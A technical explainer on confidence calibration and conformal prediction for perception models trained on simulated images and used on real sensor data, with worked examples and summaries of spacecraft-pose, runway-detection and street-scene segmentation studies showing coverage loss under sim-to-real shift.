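# Calibration and Conformal Coverage of Perception Models Moved from Simulation to Real Sensor Data

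## What confidence calibration and conformal prediction promise

A perception model uses sensor data, such as a camera image or a lidar scan, to estimate something about the world, such as the class of an object, a box around it, a label for every pixel (a segmentation), or the position and orientation of a body (its pose). Robots, cars and spacecraft act on these estimates, so their builders need to know how far to trust each one. One way to express this is a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 attached to a single answer, which should match how often answers with that score are right. Another is a conformal prediction set, a list or range of answers that should contain the true one at a rate chosen beforehand, such as 90%. Engineers need labelled examples to fit either, and for many perception models the only plentiful labelled examples come from a simulator.

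The reason is mostly the labour of labelling real images. Labelling every pixel in one frame of Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, can take a person about an hour and a half, according to *AUGCAL* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), while a renderer produces the labels along with the image. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) explains that accurate pose labels are even harder to get in orbit, so spacecraft networks typically learn from images rendered from a 3D model of the target. But rendered images leave out some of what real cameras record. Direct sunlight on a real spacecraft produces mirror-like reflections and lens flare. Real sensors add noise, and they saturate, turning a bright panel into a featureless white patch. Real shadows may also be harder or softer than the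 renderer's lighting model allows.

The sim-to-real shift is the difference between the distribution of simulated data and that of the real data a model receives in use, and it reduces accuracy. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite a segmentation network trained only on frames from the video game GTA V. On Cityscapes, it scored 53 out of 100 for overlap between predicted and true regions, against about 81 for an equivalent network trained on real frames. The shift's effect on uncertainty statements is a separate matter, and it depends on what those statements are meant to guarantee.

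### Confidence calibration

A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1, and most systems report the largest of these as the model's confidence. Confidence calibration means that this number matches how often the model is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines calibration as perfect when, for every value p, a share p of the predictions made with confidence p are correct. For example, 80 of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

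Nobody can check this for every p, because confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share a value. The usual way round is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence. A reliability diagram plots the accuracy in each bin against confidence. Perfect confidence calibration gives the diagonal, and a bin below the diagonal is overconfident. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds. The expected calibration error (ECE) takes that into account: it averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by the number of predictions in each. For N predictions in bins B₁ to B_M,

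ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − average confidence(Bₘ)|

Suppose that a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, and an engineer sorts them into three bins of equal width:

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 600 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.1 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.125, so confidence is off by 12.5 percentage points on average. Most of that comes from the top bin, where the model is overconfident. Because the formula takes absolute values, the bottom bin's slight underconfidence adds to the total instead of cancelling part of it.

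A low ECE does not guarantee that a model's confidence scores are informative or well calibrated. A model that assigns its overall accuracy to every answer has perfect confidence calibration, but its scores don't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Errors can also cancel within a bin. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give an example in which this hides almost all of the error. An input x is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an event occurs exactly when x lies between 0.25 and 0.75. The model outputs probabilities very close to 0.5 that increase slightly with x. Each output therefore corresponds to a single x, which determines whether the event occurs, so the exact error is 0.5. But if the outputs are split into two bins at 0.5, the event occurs half the time in each bin, and the binned error is close to zero.

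They also prove that, for a model with continuous outputs, no finite sample can certify a low exact calibration error without further assumptions. But if the bins are fixed in advance, the true binned ECE exceeds the estimate from N labelled examples by more than √(2 ln(1/δ)/N) with probability at most δ. For the 1,000 predictions above and δ = 0.05, that margin is about 0.077, so the measured 0.125 is compatible with a true value of 0.20.

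Neural networks tend to be overconfident. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can reduce its training loss further by raising its confidence. The common fixes leave the network unchanged and use held-out labelled data to fit a small correction to its outputs.

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, chosen to maximise the likelihood of the held-out labels. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give a top confidence of 0.87. With T = 2 they become 2, 1 and 0, and the top confidence drops to 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes that the fitted T usually exceeds 1, which lowers the top confidence. In 2017 experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of one 110-layer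 image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3%.

Platt scaling is an older, related method with two parameters, designed for binary classifiers. It passes the logit z through a logistic function, σ(az + b), and fits a and b to the held-out labels. The extra parameter, b, lets it shift the logit as well as scale it.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability. It fits the non-decreasing step function with the lowest squared error on the held-out outcomes. Because it is more flexible than the parametric fits, it needs more data, and with several classes it can change which class has the highest probability.

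Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out data and the test data come from the same distribution. A correction fitted on simulated images may therefore not transfer to real ones.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out data, which the literature confusingly calls a calibration set. The term is unrelated to whether the confidence scores are well calibrated. Split conformal prediction, the most widely used version, works as follows.

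1. Train the model and freeze it. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that grows as the candidate label y fits the model's output for input x less well. For a classifier, a simple choice is 1 minus the softmax value of y.
2. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the calibration set. Compute the score of the true label for each.
3. Choose a miscoverage level α, the share of cases in which the set may miss the truth, and compute the rank k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
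4. Sort the n scores. The k-th smallest is the threshold τ.
5. For a new input, put every label whose score is at most τ into the prediction set.

With n = 999 and α = 0.1, the rank is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900, so τ is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 0.83, a class enters the set when its softmax value is at least 0.17. For a new image with softmax values of 0.55 for car, 0.30 for van, 0.10 for truck and 0.05 for bus, the set is {car, van}.

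Coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the true label. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a short proof that coverage reaches 90%, using only the ranks of the scores. The new image's true label has a score too, although nobody can compute it in operation because the label is unknown. Together with the 999 calibration scores, it makes 1,000. If the 1,000 examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would leave their joint distribution unchanged, and no two scores tie, then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The set contains the true label exactly when the label's score is at most τ, which happens exactly when that score is among the lowest 900, so the chance of coverage is 900/1,000.

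For other values of n the chance is k/(n+1). Rounding up adds less than 1 to (n+1)(1−α), so coverage lies between 1−α and 1−α + 1/(n+1). With n = 999 and α = 0.1, those limits are 90% and 90.1%. Tied scores can push coverage above the upper limit but not below the lower one. If the calibration set has fewer than k scores, τ is infinite and the prediction set contains every label. This happens with fewer than nine examples at α = 0.1 and fewer than 99 at α = 0.01.

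This argument requires exchangeability and a score function fixed without the calibration examples. It does not require an accurate model. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are the two halves of a randomly shuffled pool of images. Consecutive video frames generally are not, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. An engineer has only one, so the actual coverage may be higher or lower. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that with 1,000 calibration examples and α = 0.1, coverage over infinitely many test images typically falls between 88% and 92%.

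The choice of score determines what the sets look like. The simple softmax score gives small sets on average, but it tends to cover hard cases too rarely and easy ones too often. Adaptive prediction sets address this. Adding classes from the most likely downwards until their softmax values total 1−α would be enough if those values were true probabilities, but in practice they are not. Suppose a model always gives its top three classes 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the first is right 70% of the time and the third the other 30%. Its top confidence is perfectly calibrated, but adding classes until the total passes 0.9 gives the first two, which include the true class only 70% of the time.

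The adaptive method therefore uses that running total as the score, summing softmax values from the top class down to and including the true class. It then computes τ from the calibration set in the usual way and uses it instead of 1−α as the stopping point. If τ is 0.93, the image above gets {car, van, truck}, since car and van total only 0.85. An image with 0.97 for car gets {car} alone, because the method includes the class that takes the total past τ.

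In regression, the label is a quantity. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for autonomous systems, suggests using the size of the prediction error as the score. The threshold is then an error radius. If the 900th smallest of 999 errors in estimated distance is 0.4 metres, the prediction set for a new object is the estimate plus or minus 0.4 metres. That radius is the same for easy and hard images. Dividing each error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty, u(x), gives a radius of τ·u(x), which grows with that uncertainty.

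Chenni and colleagues apply a score of this adaptive kind, from earlier work by Heng Yang and Marco Pavone, to spacecraft. Their network locates 11 known points on the craft in the image, each with a confidence p. To get the score, they multiply each point's error in pixels by its confidence and take the largest of the 11 products. The resulting set is a disk of radius τ/p around each predicted point, so halving the confidence doubles the radius. Because the score is the largest product, the probability that all 11 true points lie inside their disks is at least 1−α. The set of poses that would place every point inside its disk therefore also contains the true pose with probability at least 1−α.

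### What falls outside the guarantee

The guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all inputs. If 90% of a vehicle's frames are from daylight and 10% are from night, prediction sets that always contain the truth by day and never by night still have 90% coverage. Conditional coverage would require 90% for each input separately, and no useful method can guarantee it in general. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method with this property under every possible distribution must include each possible label with probability at least 1−α. A method that ignored the data and returned every label 90% of the time and none the other 10% would do as well. This limit arises because a finite sample cannot rule out odd behaviour at an input it does not contain. Coverage within groups is feasible if someone fixes the groups in advance and computes a threshold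 for each. Every group needs its own calibration examples, so a fleet with few labelled night frames gets a crude night threshold.

The guarantee also does not limit the size of the prediction sets. If the scores were random noise, a ten-class problem at α = 0.1 would produce sets of about nine random classes, which would meet the coverage guarantee but be useless. Small sets require a good model and a well-chosen score.

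The rank argument requires exchangeability, which fails when the calibration images are simulated and the test images are real. The new score comes from a different distribution and need not take each rank equally often. Chenni and colleagues explain why coverage is likely to fall. If a network errs more on real images without lowering its confidence to match, real scores run higher than simulated ones. The simulated threshold is then too small, and the sets miss the truth more often than α allows, as tests on real images confirm. These failures can be silent, meaning that the set is non-empty and looks plausible but excludes the truth.

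Either confidence calibration or coverage can fail while the other holds. Multiplying all the logits of an ordinary classifier by ten pushes its confidences towards 1 without changing its accuracy, so its ECE rises sharply. If the threshold is recomputed on the new scores, the sets still cover at least 90%. Coverage fails instead if a model is always 95% confident on simulated images and right on 95% of them, and always 70% confident on real images and right on 70%. Its confidence calibration is perfect on both. With the simple softmax score and α = 0.1, the simulated calibration set gives τ = 0.05. On a real image even the top class scores 0.30, so every set is empty and coverage is zero. The example is extreme, but it shows that a good ECE on real images is no evidence of coverage there, so an engineer who relies on both statements has to test both.

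### Three kinds of shift

The way a simulator differs from the real world determines which data can correct for the difference. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label does not. For example, a real camera may produce far more frames with noise or glare than the renderer did, but any given image would have the same label in both settings. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume covariate shift in their sim-to-real work, a common assumption in methods that train on unlabelled real images.

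In label shift, by contrast, the frequencies of the labels change but the appearance of each class does not. For example, a simulator might put a cyclist in one of every three scenes to give the model enough training examples, when only one in fifty real scenes contains one. Pure label shift must be rare between simulation and reality, since it would require rendered cyclists to look exactly like real ones.

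The relation between input and label can also change. If the 3D model of a satellite is 5% too large, an image that corresponds to a distance of 21 metres in simulation corresponds to 20 metres in orbit. A network that learned the simulated relation perfectly will then place the satellite too far away. Different labelling rules have a similar effect, for instance if a simulator draws boxes around whole cars and human annotators box only the visible part.

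Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, in principle, weighting the calibration examples restores the guarantee in all of these cases, if each weight reflects how much more likely the example is in the new distribution than in the old. These weights are hard to find in practice. Under covariate shift they depend only on the input, so they can be estimated from unlabelled real images, and under label shift they depend only on the label. If the relation between input and label has changed, they depend on both, and estimating them takes labelled real examples or outside knowledge of what changed. The theorem also requires that anything the real sensor can produce had some chance of appearing in simulation. A simulator that never renders lens flare does not meet this condition, and weighting its images cannot make up for the missing ones.

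## Measuring how much coverage is lost on real images

Coverage on real images is the share of them whose true label scores at or below τ, the threshold set in simulation. Measuring it requires running the model on labelled real images and computing the score of each true label. Few researchers have published this measurement for a perception model. The clearest examples come from two studies of November 2026, both on photographs of the same spacecraft mock-up. Their results differ widely, and working out how a shift in the scores reduces coverage helps explain why.

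### From a shift in scores to a loss of coverage

Differences in appearance between simulated and real images affect coverage only if they change the distribution of the scores. Images from a renderer that leaves out sensor noise are easy to tell from real ones, but if the noise does not change the network's outputs, real and simulated scores have the same distribution and coverage stays at 1 − α. A small reflection that a person would barely notice can lower coverage much more if the network mistakes it for a corner of the spacecraft.

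The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. One such event is that the true label scores at most τ. For a new simulated image, the probability of this event is at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets. For a real image it can be lower, but not by more than the distance. Chenni and colleagues, who take the result from earlier work by Rina Foygel Barber and others, write it as

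coverage ≥ 1 − α − d_TV(P, Q)

where P and Q are the distributions of the scores on calibration images and on real test images.

Suppose the score is the size of an error in metres, and simulated errors follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the fraction of errors larger than t is e^(−t). With α = 0.1 and a large calibration set, τ is the error that 10% of simulated images exceed, which is ln 10 = 2.303. If real errors are exponential with mean 2, a fraction e^(−2.303/2) = 0.316 of them exceed τ, so coverage is 68.4% instead of 90%.

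The distance follows from the point where the two densities cross, because the gap between the cumulative shares is widest there. They cross at 2 ln 2 = 1.386. Three quarters of the simulated errors lie below that point, but only half of the real ones, so the distance is 0.25 and the bound gives 65%. Other choices of α give different losses:

| α | τ | Nominal coverage | Real coverage | Lower bound |
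|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.605 | 99% | 90.0% | 74% |
| 0.05 | 2.996 | 95% | 77.6% | 70% |
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 90% | 68.4% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 1.386 | 75% | 50.0% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 50% | 29.3% | 25% |

The shift is the same in every row, but the coverage loss ranges from 9 points at α = 0.01 to 25 points at α = 0.25, where τ falls on the crossing point and the bound is exact. Coverage measured at one α is therefore a poor guide to coverage at another.

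The bound is more useful for explaining a loss of coverage than for predicting one. To compute the distance, an engineer needs scores from labelled real images, and with those images it is easier to count coverage directly. The same argument works with the distance between the distributions of the labelled images themselves, but that distance is at least as large as the distance between scores. If rendered images are always distinguishable from real ones, this image distance is 1, and the bound allows coverage to be zero.

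Jang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Vision-Based Autonomous Aerial Refueling*, state a more general version of the bound that also applies to dependent examples, such as frames from one flight. It replaces the single distance with an average, over the calibration examples, of the change in the joint distribution of all the data when that example is swapped with the test example. They add that this bound can't be computed in practice either.

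### Keypoint sets on SPEED+

SPEED+ is a public dataset for estimating the pose of a satellite called Tango. It contains 59,960 rendered images and 9,531 photographs of a mock-up in a laboratory, all with pose labels. The 6,740 "lightbox" photographs show the mock-up in diffuse light that resembles sunlight reflected from Earth. The other 2,791 photographs, called "sunlamp", show it in a direct beam that imitates the Sun.

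*Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (Dolgov, 2026) reports that the distributions of satellite distance and pose match across all three sets. Any extra difficulty on the photographs must therefore come from appearance. The renderer shades foil and metal with an empirical formula chosen for speed, which misses sharp highlights and hard shadows.

Chenni and colleagues trained their keypoint network on 47,966 of the rendered images, took the calibration set from the other 11,994, and tested on all the photographs. For each of the satellite's 11 known points, the network produces a heatmap, which they normalise to a probability distribution over pixels. The most likely pixel is the predicted location, and its probability is the confidence p. The score is the largest product of p and pixel error among the 11 points, so it is highest when the network is confident and wrong.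 An error of 20 pixels gives a product of 10 if p is 0.5, but only 1 if p is 0.05.

The prediction set contains every pose that places all 11 points inside their disks of radius τ/p. Each disk gives a quadratic inequality in the entries of the pose's rotation matrix and translation vector, and a linear inequality keeps the point in front of the camera.

This set's irregular shape is hard to compute, but coverage is easy to check because the true pose is in the set exactly when all 11 true points lie in their disks. To get a single estimate, the method repeatedly picks three of the points, samples a location in each of their disks and solves for the poses that fit. It then averages the poses that place all 11 points inside their disks.

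Sometimes no pose can place every point inside its disk, so the pose set is empty. An empty set misses the true pose but warns the operator. A non-empty set that excludes the true pose gives no warning. The table shows both kinds of miss when the calibration images are simulated. The last column, computed from the others, gives the share of non-empty sets that exclude the true pose.

| Photographs | α | Coverage | Empty sets | Silent failures | Wrong among non-empty sets |
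|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightbox | 0.1 | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% | 9% |
| Lightbox | 0.2 | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% | 57% |
| Lightbox | 0.3 | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% | 81% |
| Sunlamp | 0.1 | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% | 22% |
| Sunlamp | 0.2 | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% | 79% |
| Sunlamp | 0.3 | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% | 95% |

The last column shows the error rates a spacecraft would face if it rejected empty sets and trusted the rest. On sunlamp, the share of silent failures drops between α = 0.2 and α = 0.3 only because more of the sets are empty, and nearly all of the non-empty sets are wrong.

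By counting empty sets over many real images, an operator could have noticed without labels that the guarantee had failed, though not which of the non-empty sets to distrust. An empty set cannot contain the true pose, so if the guarantee held, at most a share α of images would have empty sets in the long run. The share exceeds α in all six rows.

A pose set can be wrong but non-empty, because errors in different points may be consistent with each other. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes the same weakness in a related check for aircraft. A network locates the four corners of a runway and estimates the uncertainty of each. The system then fits a pose to the corners and rejects the result if the remaining discrepancies are too large for the estimated uncertainties. In tests, the check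 clearly separated normal predictions from ones that misplaced the runway's far end by 184 metres. But it performs worse as the corner errors become more correlated. In the extreme case, a wrong pose fits all the predicted corners perfectly and the check cannot detect it. Checking for an empty pose set relies on the same sort of inconsistency, so it too is likely to miss errors that shift all the points together.

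At α = 0.05, the simulated threshold does reach its nominal 95% coverage on real images. Chenni and colleagues measured 96.6% on lightbox and 96.8% on sunlamp, compared with 10.4% and 1.5% at α = 0.3. Coverage rises this much because most real scores lie between those two thresholds. About 49% of lightbox scores fall between the thresholds for α = 0.2 and α = 0.1, an interval that holds only about 10% of simulated scores. Yet only 3.4% of lightbox scores exceed the threshold for α = 0.05, compared with about 5% of simulated ones. A typical photograph therefore scores much higher than a typical rendered image, but the worst rendered images score at least as high as nearly all the photographs, so a threshold set by those images is high enough to cover the real ones.

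This success is fragile because it depends on the network failing badly on a few per cent of the rendered images. If a better network or a cleaner calibration set removed those failures, τ would fall, and coverage on the photographs might fall too. It also requires larger, less precise disks. In two example photographs, the median disk radius was about 11 pixels at α = 0.1 and under 4 pixels at α = 0.3, and the disks are larger still at α = 0.05.

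These figures also show how loose the total variation bound can be. At α = 0.3, about 70% of simulated scores lie below the threshold but only 10.4% of lightbox scores do, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least about 0.60. For sunlamp, the gap at α = 0.2 implies a distance of at least 0.69. At α = 0.05, the bound can therefore guarantee at most about 35% coverage on lightbox and 26% on sunlamp, while measured coverage was above 96% on both.

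A test of accuracy would not have revealed the problem either. At α = 0.3, the averaged pose had a median position error of 2.8 cm on lightbox and 4.8 cm on sunlamp, although the sets covered only 10.4% and 1.5% of the images. The network's estimates were often good, but the sets were too small for the errors that remained. A miss of three pixels lowers coverage as much as a miss of three hundred, so coverage needs to be reported with a measure of error. When Chenni and colleagues instead calibrated on simulated images translated to look real, silent failures fell to at most 3.3% of the photographs.

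### Direct pose regression on the same photographs

Dolgov used a simpler estimator, which maps the whole image directly to a position and an orientation. It consists of a ResNet-50, a standard image network pretrained on ordinary photographs, and a small head that turns the network's features into a pose. Dolgov trained four versions of the estimator on 28,000 SPEED+ renderings, using three random seeds for each. In two versions, Dolgov froze the pretrained network (the backbone) and trained only the head. In the other two, Dolgov also trained the backbone's last stage. One version of each kind used augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images in brightness, contrast, glare, blur and noise.

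Each run used 1,000 simulated images held out from training as its calibration set. The orientation score was the angle between the predicted and true orientations, and the position score was the error in metres. The threshold is the half-angle of a cone around the predicted orientation, or the radius of a sphere around the predicted position. It is the same for every image because the score includes no measure of confidence. The table gives the ranges over three seeds at α = 0.1.

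| Backbone | Augmentation | Cone half-angle | Coverage, new simulated images | Coverage, lightbox | Coverage, sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | No | 124–132° | 89–90% | 64–71% | 53–59% |
| Frozen | Yes | 136–138° | 89–91% | 75–76% | 70–71% |
| Adapted | No | 26–31° | 89–90% | 21–27% | 9–13% |
| Adapted | Yes | 28–33° | 91% | 33–38% | 13–15% |

Coverage on new simulated images was close to 90% for every version, so the conformal procedure worked. On the photographs, the orientation cones from the adapted backbone without augmentation missed the true orientation about three times in four under diffuse light (lightbox) and about nine times in ten under the lamp (sunlamp). The position spheres did little better, with 33–35% coverage on lightbox and 14–18% on sunlamp. A cone or sphere around an estimate is never empty, so the output gives no sign of any of these misses.

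Dolgov also calculated that the cones' half-angle would have to grow five to six times, to about 160°, to cover 90% of sunlamp orientations. The share of all possible orientations within an angle θ of a given one is (θ − sin θ)/π, with θ in radians. The original cones therefore hold less than 1% of all orientations, and the enlarged ones would hold about 78%, so they would be almost useless for navigation.

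This happens because the real errors are large and broadly spread. For this version, the median orientation error was about 52° on lightbox and between 75° and 88° on sunlamp, depending on the seed. Dolgov tested whether the network was confusing the satellite with a flipped copy of itself, which would have produced many errors near 180°. Errors of that size were rarer than random guessing would produce.

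A small loss of coverage on real images is useful only if the prediction sets are small enough to use. The frozen backbone had higher coverage on real images than the adapted backbone, even though it was less accurate. Without augmentation, its average orientation error on sunlamp was 115°, compared with 88° for the adapted backbone and 126° for random guessing. Its coverage was higher because its errors on simulated images were already large, so calibration produced cones that hold 42–49% of all orientations, and the real errors were less likely to exceed them. Some still weaker heads, trained on 4,000 images, came closest to the nominal 90%, with 85–87% on lightbox and 83–85% on sunlamp, but their cones held about 80% of all orientations.

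Augmentation helped mostly on the lightbox images. With the adapted backbone, it reduced the orientation error on lightbox by about 10° on every seed and raised coverage from 21–27% to 33–38%. On sunlamp, the error fell on two seeds and rose on the third, and coverage barely changed. Dolgov suggests that smooth changes in brightness and a soft patch of glare resemble lightbox's diffuse light more than sunlamp's direct beam, which produces hard shadows and saturated pixels. An experiment that removed blur, noise and glare did not settle which augmentations mattered, because repeating one run on different hardware changed its sunlamp error by about as much as removing them did.

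With the frozen backbone, the order was reversed, and augmentation reduced the error more on sunlamp than on lightbox. Augmentation also increased the errors on simulated images, which widened the cones and accounts for some of the higher coverage in the second row of the table.

BatchNorm layers rescale a network's intermediate values using a mean and variance stored from training, which may be wrong for real images. In another experiment, Dolgov re-estimated these statistics in the adapted stage from half of the photographs in each set, without labels, and tested on the other half. The average orientation error fell by about 5° on lightbox and 9° on sunlamp. But coverage with the original cones reached only 24–40% on lightbox and 11–20% on sunlamp, with or without augmentation, because the remaining errors were still far larger than the ones that had set the cone size.

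The averages conceal a strong dependence on distance. Dolgov divided the images into five bins of distance to the satellite and measured how often the position sphere contained the truth. These are the results for the adapted backbone without augmentation, averaged over the seeds:

| Distance | New simulated images | Lightbox | Sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3.8 m | 92.9% | 58.2% | 58.4% |
| 3.8–5.3 m | 95.0% | 39.1% | 23.1% |
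| 5.3–6.7 m | 92.7% | 27.8% | 3.5% |
| 6.7–8.3 m | 89.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% |
| 8.3 m or more | 80.9% | 24.9% | 0.1% |

On the sunlamp images, coverage falls from more than half at close range to almost zero beyond 6.7 metres. For each additional metre of true distance, the adapted networks' estimates rose by only 0.11 to 0.33 metres, compared with about one metre on simulated images. They therefore placed distant satellites much too close, and a sphere with a radius of about 0.4 metres was too small to cover the error.

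Dividing the position error by the distance before computing the threshold did not help. On simulated images it reversed the trend, so that coverage rose from 73.9% in the nearest bin to 96.4% in the farthest. On sunlamp, coverage still fell with distance, from 35.0% to 0.2%. Orientation coverage on sunlamp was low at every distance, between 7% and 12%. A spacecraft starting its approach from ten metres would get its least reliable position spheres first, which the overall sunlamp figure of 14–18% does not show.

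### Why the two studies differ so much

On the same photographs and at the same α, Chenni and colleagues measured coverage of 80.4% and 66.0%, while Dolgov's adapted backbone without augmentation reached at most 27% and 13%. The most obvious difference is the estimator. Chenni and colleagues' keypoint network, with centimetre-level median position errors, should lose much less coverage than Dolgov's regressor, whose typical orientation error on the photographs exceeds 50°. Dolgov describes the regressor as a diagnostic baseline that should not be deployed as a navigator.

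The two methods also use different scores. In the keypoint method, a hard image can lower the network's confidence, which enlarges the disks and makes a miss less likely. Dolgov's cones stay the same size however strange the image is. The larger disks protect coverage only to the extent that confidence falls as errors grow, and on the photographs it did not fall enough to prevent losses.

The third difference is in the upper tail of the simulated scores. A score that takes the worst of 11 points is large whenever any one of them fails, so a few bad renderings can push the threshold well above the typical score. Lowering α from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the keypoint method's sunlamp coverage from 66.0% to 96.8%, whereas Dolgov's cones would have needed to be five to six times wider to reach 90%. The keypoint method's advantage at α = 0.1 is therefore partly due to the choice of α, and at α = 0.3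 its coverage is 10.4% and 1.5%.

Neither study changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. Applying a fixed pixel radius to the keypoint network, without the confidence weighting, would be a simple way to separate the effect of the score from that of the estimator.

Coverage also varies between training runs. Dolgov's three seeds gave coverages from 9.0% to 12.9%, a wider range than sampling error would explain. With 2,791 sunlamp photographs, the sampling error on a coverage of 10% is about one percentage point either way. Chenni and colleagues tested a single keypoint network, so the spread between training runs for their method is unknown.

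Both sets of results concern a single satellite, and the real images show a mock-up of it in a laboratory. Neither study had labelled images from orbit. An actual approach may involve another camera, the Earth in the background or surfaces that have aged in space, and coverage there could be higher or lower than in the laboratory. In the two studies, coverage on photographs of the mock-up ranged from 9% to 80%, even though the 90% guarantee was valid on SPEED+ renderings of the same satellite.

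### Measurements in other tasks

For most other perception tasks, the published tests do not isolate this loss. There appear to be no comparable measurements for depth estimation or lidar. In image classification, *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) includes an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that takes its calibration images from a generative model instead of a simulator. Calibrating on the generated images alone missed the target coverage, with too little coverage for some classes and too much for others, depending on how the generated images of each class differed from the real ones. The overall average can therefore look acceptable while prediction sets for particular classes often miss the correct label.

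Object detection adds a complication because a detector may miss the object. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) calibrates and tests on the same dataset, so it shows coverage without a shift. Before calibration, only 10.6% of the detector's boxes contained the whole signal. Enlarging the boxes by conformal prediction, with a nominal coverage of 90%, raised this to 92.1% with a margin in pixels and 89.4% with a margin proportional to the box's size. Both coverage figures count only the signals that the detector found.

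Measuring coverage only among detected signals could hide most of the loss when a detector trained in simulation is used on real images. Suppose the detector finds 60 of 100 real signals and its boxes fully contain 54 of them. Coverage among detected signals is 90%, but 46 of the 100 signals have no box that fully contains them. Reports of detection coverage therefore need to include the detection rate.

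Moving a calibrated model onto a robot can cause a shift even if the simulator is perfect, and coverage on a fixed set of photographs would not reveal it. *Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) uses conformal prediction to enlarge the 3D boxes that a walking robot draws around obstacles. The score for a room is the smallest enlargement that encloses every obstacle from every sampled position of the robot. In 100 new simulated rooms, a version that averages over positions instead exceeded its permitted rate of missed obstacles at every level tried. Calibration changes the boxes and therefore the robot's path, which leads to viewpoints that the calibration data did not represent.

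The team also ran the robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs, but they measured missed obstacles and collisions, not the coverage of individual boxes. A planner may avoid a chair even when the box leaves out one of its legs, so a low collision rate does not establish coverage. Thirty runs are also too few to rule out a fairly common failure, since a system that fails in 9% of rooms has about a 6% chance of passing all 30.

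In aviation, most of the evidence comes from simulated images. Jang and colleagues computed prediction sets for the gap between an aircraft's refuelling probe and the basket a tanker trails on a hose, and tested them in a flight simulator. Valentin and colleagues checked their runway network's uncertainty estimates on images held out from its training data. The network was slightly overconfident even on those images, and they suggest that a safety-critical system might increase its predicted standard deviations by about 20%. That correction applies to the held-out images, and they call for further studies on real ones.

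Outside spacecraft research, the nearest thing to a measurement of lost coverage comes from runway detection. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) reports on two detectors trained on 11,546 synthetic images, with predicted boxes enlarged to contain the whole runway at a nominal rate of 70%. Coverage was between 73.9% and 77.1%. The team notes that setting a separate threshold for each of the four sides at α/4 tends to push coverage above the nominal level.

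But the test images were a mixture of synthetic and real ones, and the results are not broken down by type. If a fifth of the images were real and coverage on the synthetic ones was 85%, an overall figure of 76% would mean 40% coverage on the real ones. The dataset, *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023), consists mainly of Google Earth images, with some hand-labelled frames from real landing footage. The loss could be measured directly, without new data, by calibrating on the Google Earth images and counting coverage on the real frames alone.

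## Correcting confidence scores when only simulated images have labels

When a model moves to real images, its confidence scores become unreliable for much the same reason that its prediction sets lose coverage: neither was fitted to the mistakes it makes on those images. Engineers typically have many labelled simulated images and many unlabelled real ones, but almost no labelled real ones. Several methods try to correct the scores using these data. Most of the tests use street scenes, because Cityscapes has labelled real images that researchers can use to check the results.

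### How far off the scores are

Cygert, Wróblewski and colleagues (2021) trained a segmentation network on frames from GTA V in *Closer Look at the Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation under Distributional Shift*. On new GTA V frames, the network labelled 96.6% of pixels correctly, with an ECE of 0.16%. On real frames from Cityscapes, it labelled 60.1% correctly, with an ECE of 23.36%. If all of the calibration error on Cityscapes was overconfidence, the network's average confidence there was about 83%, which means confidence fell far less than accuracy did.

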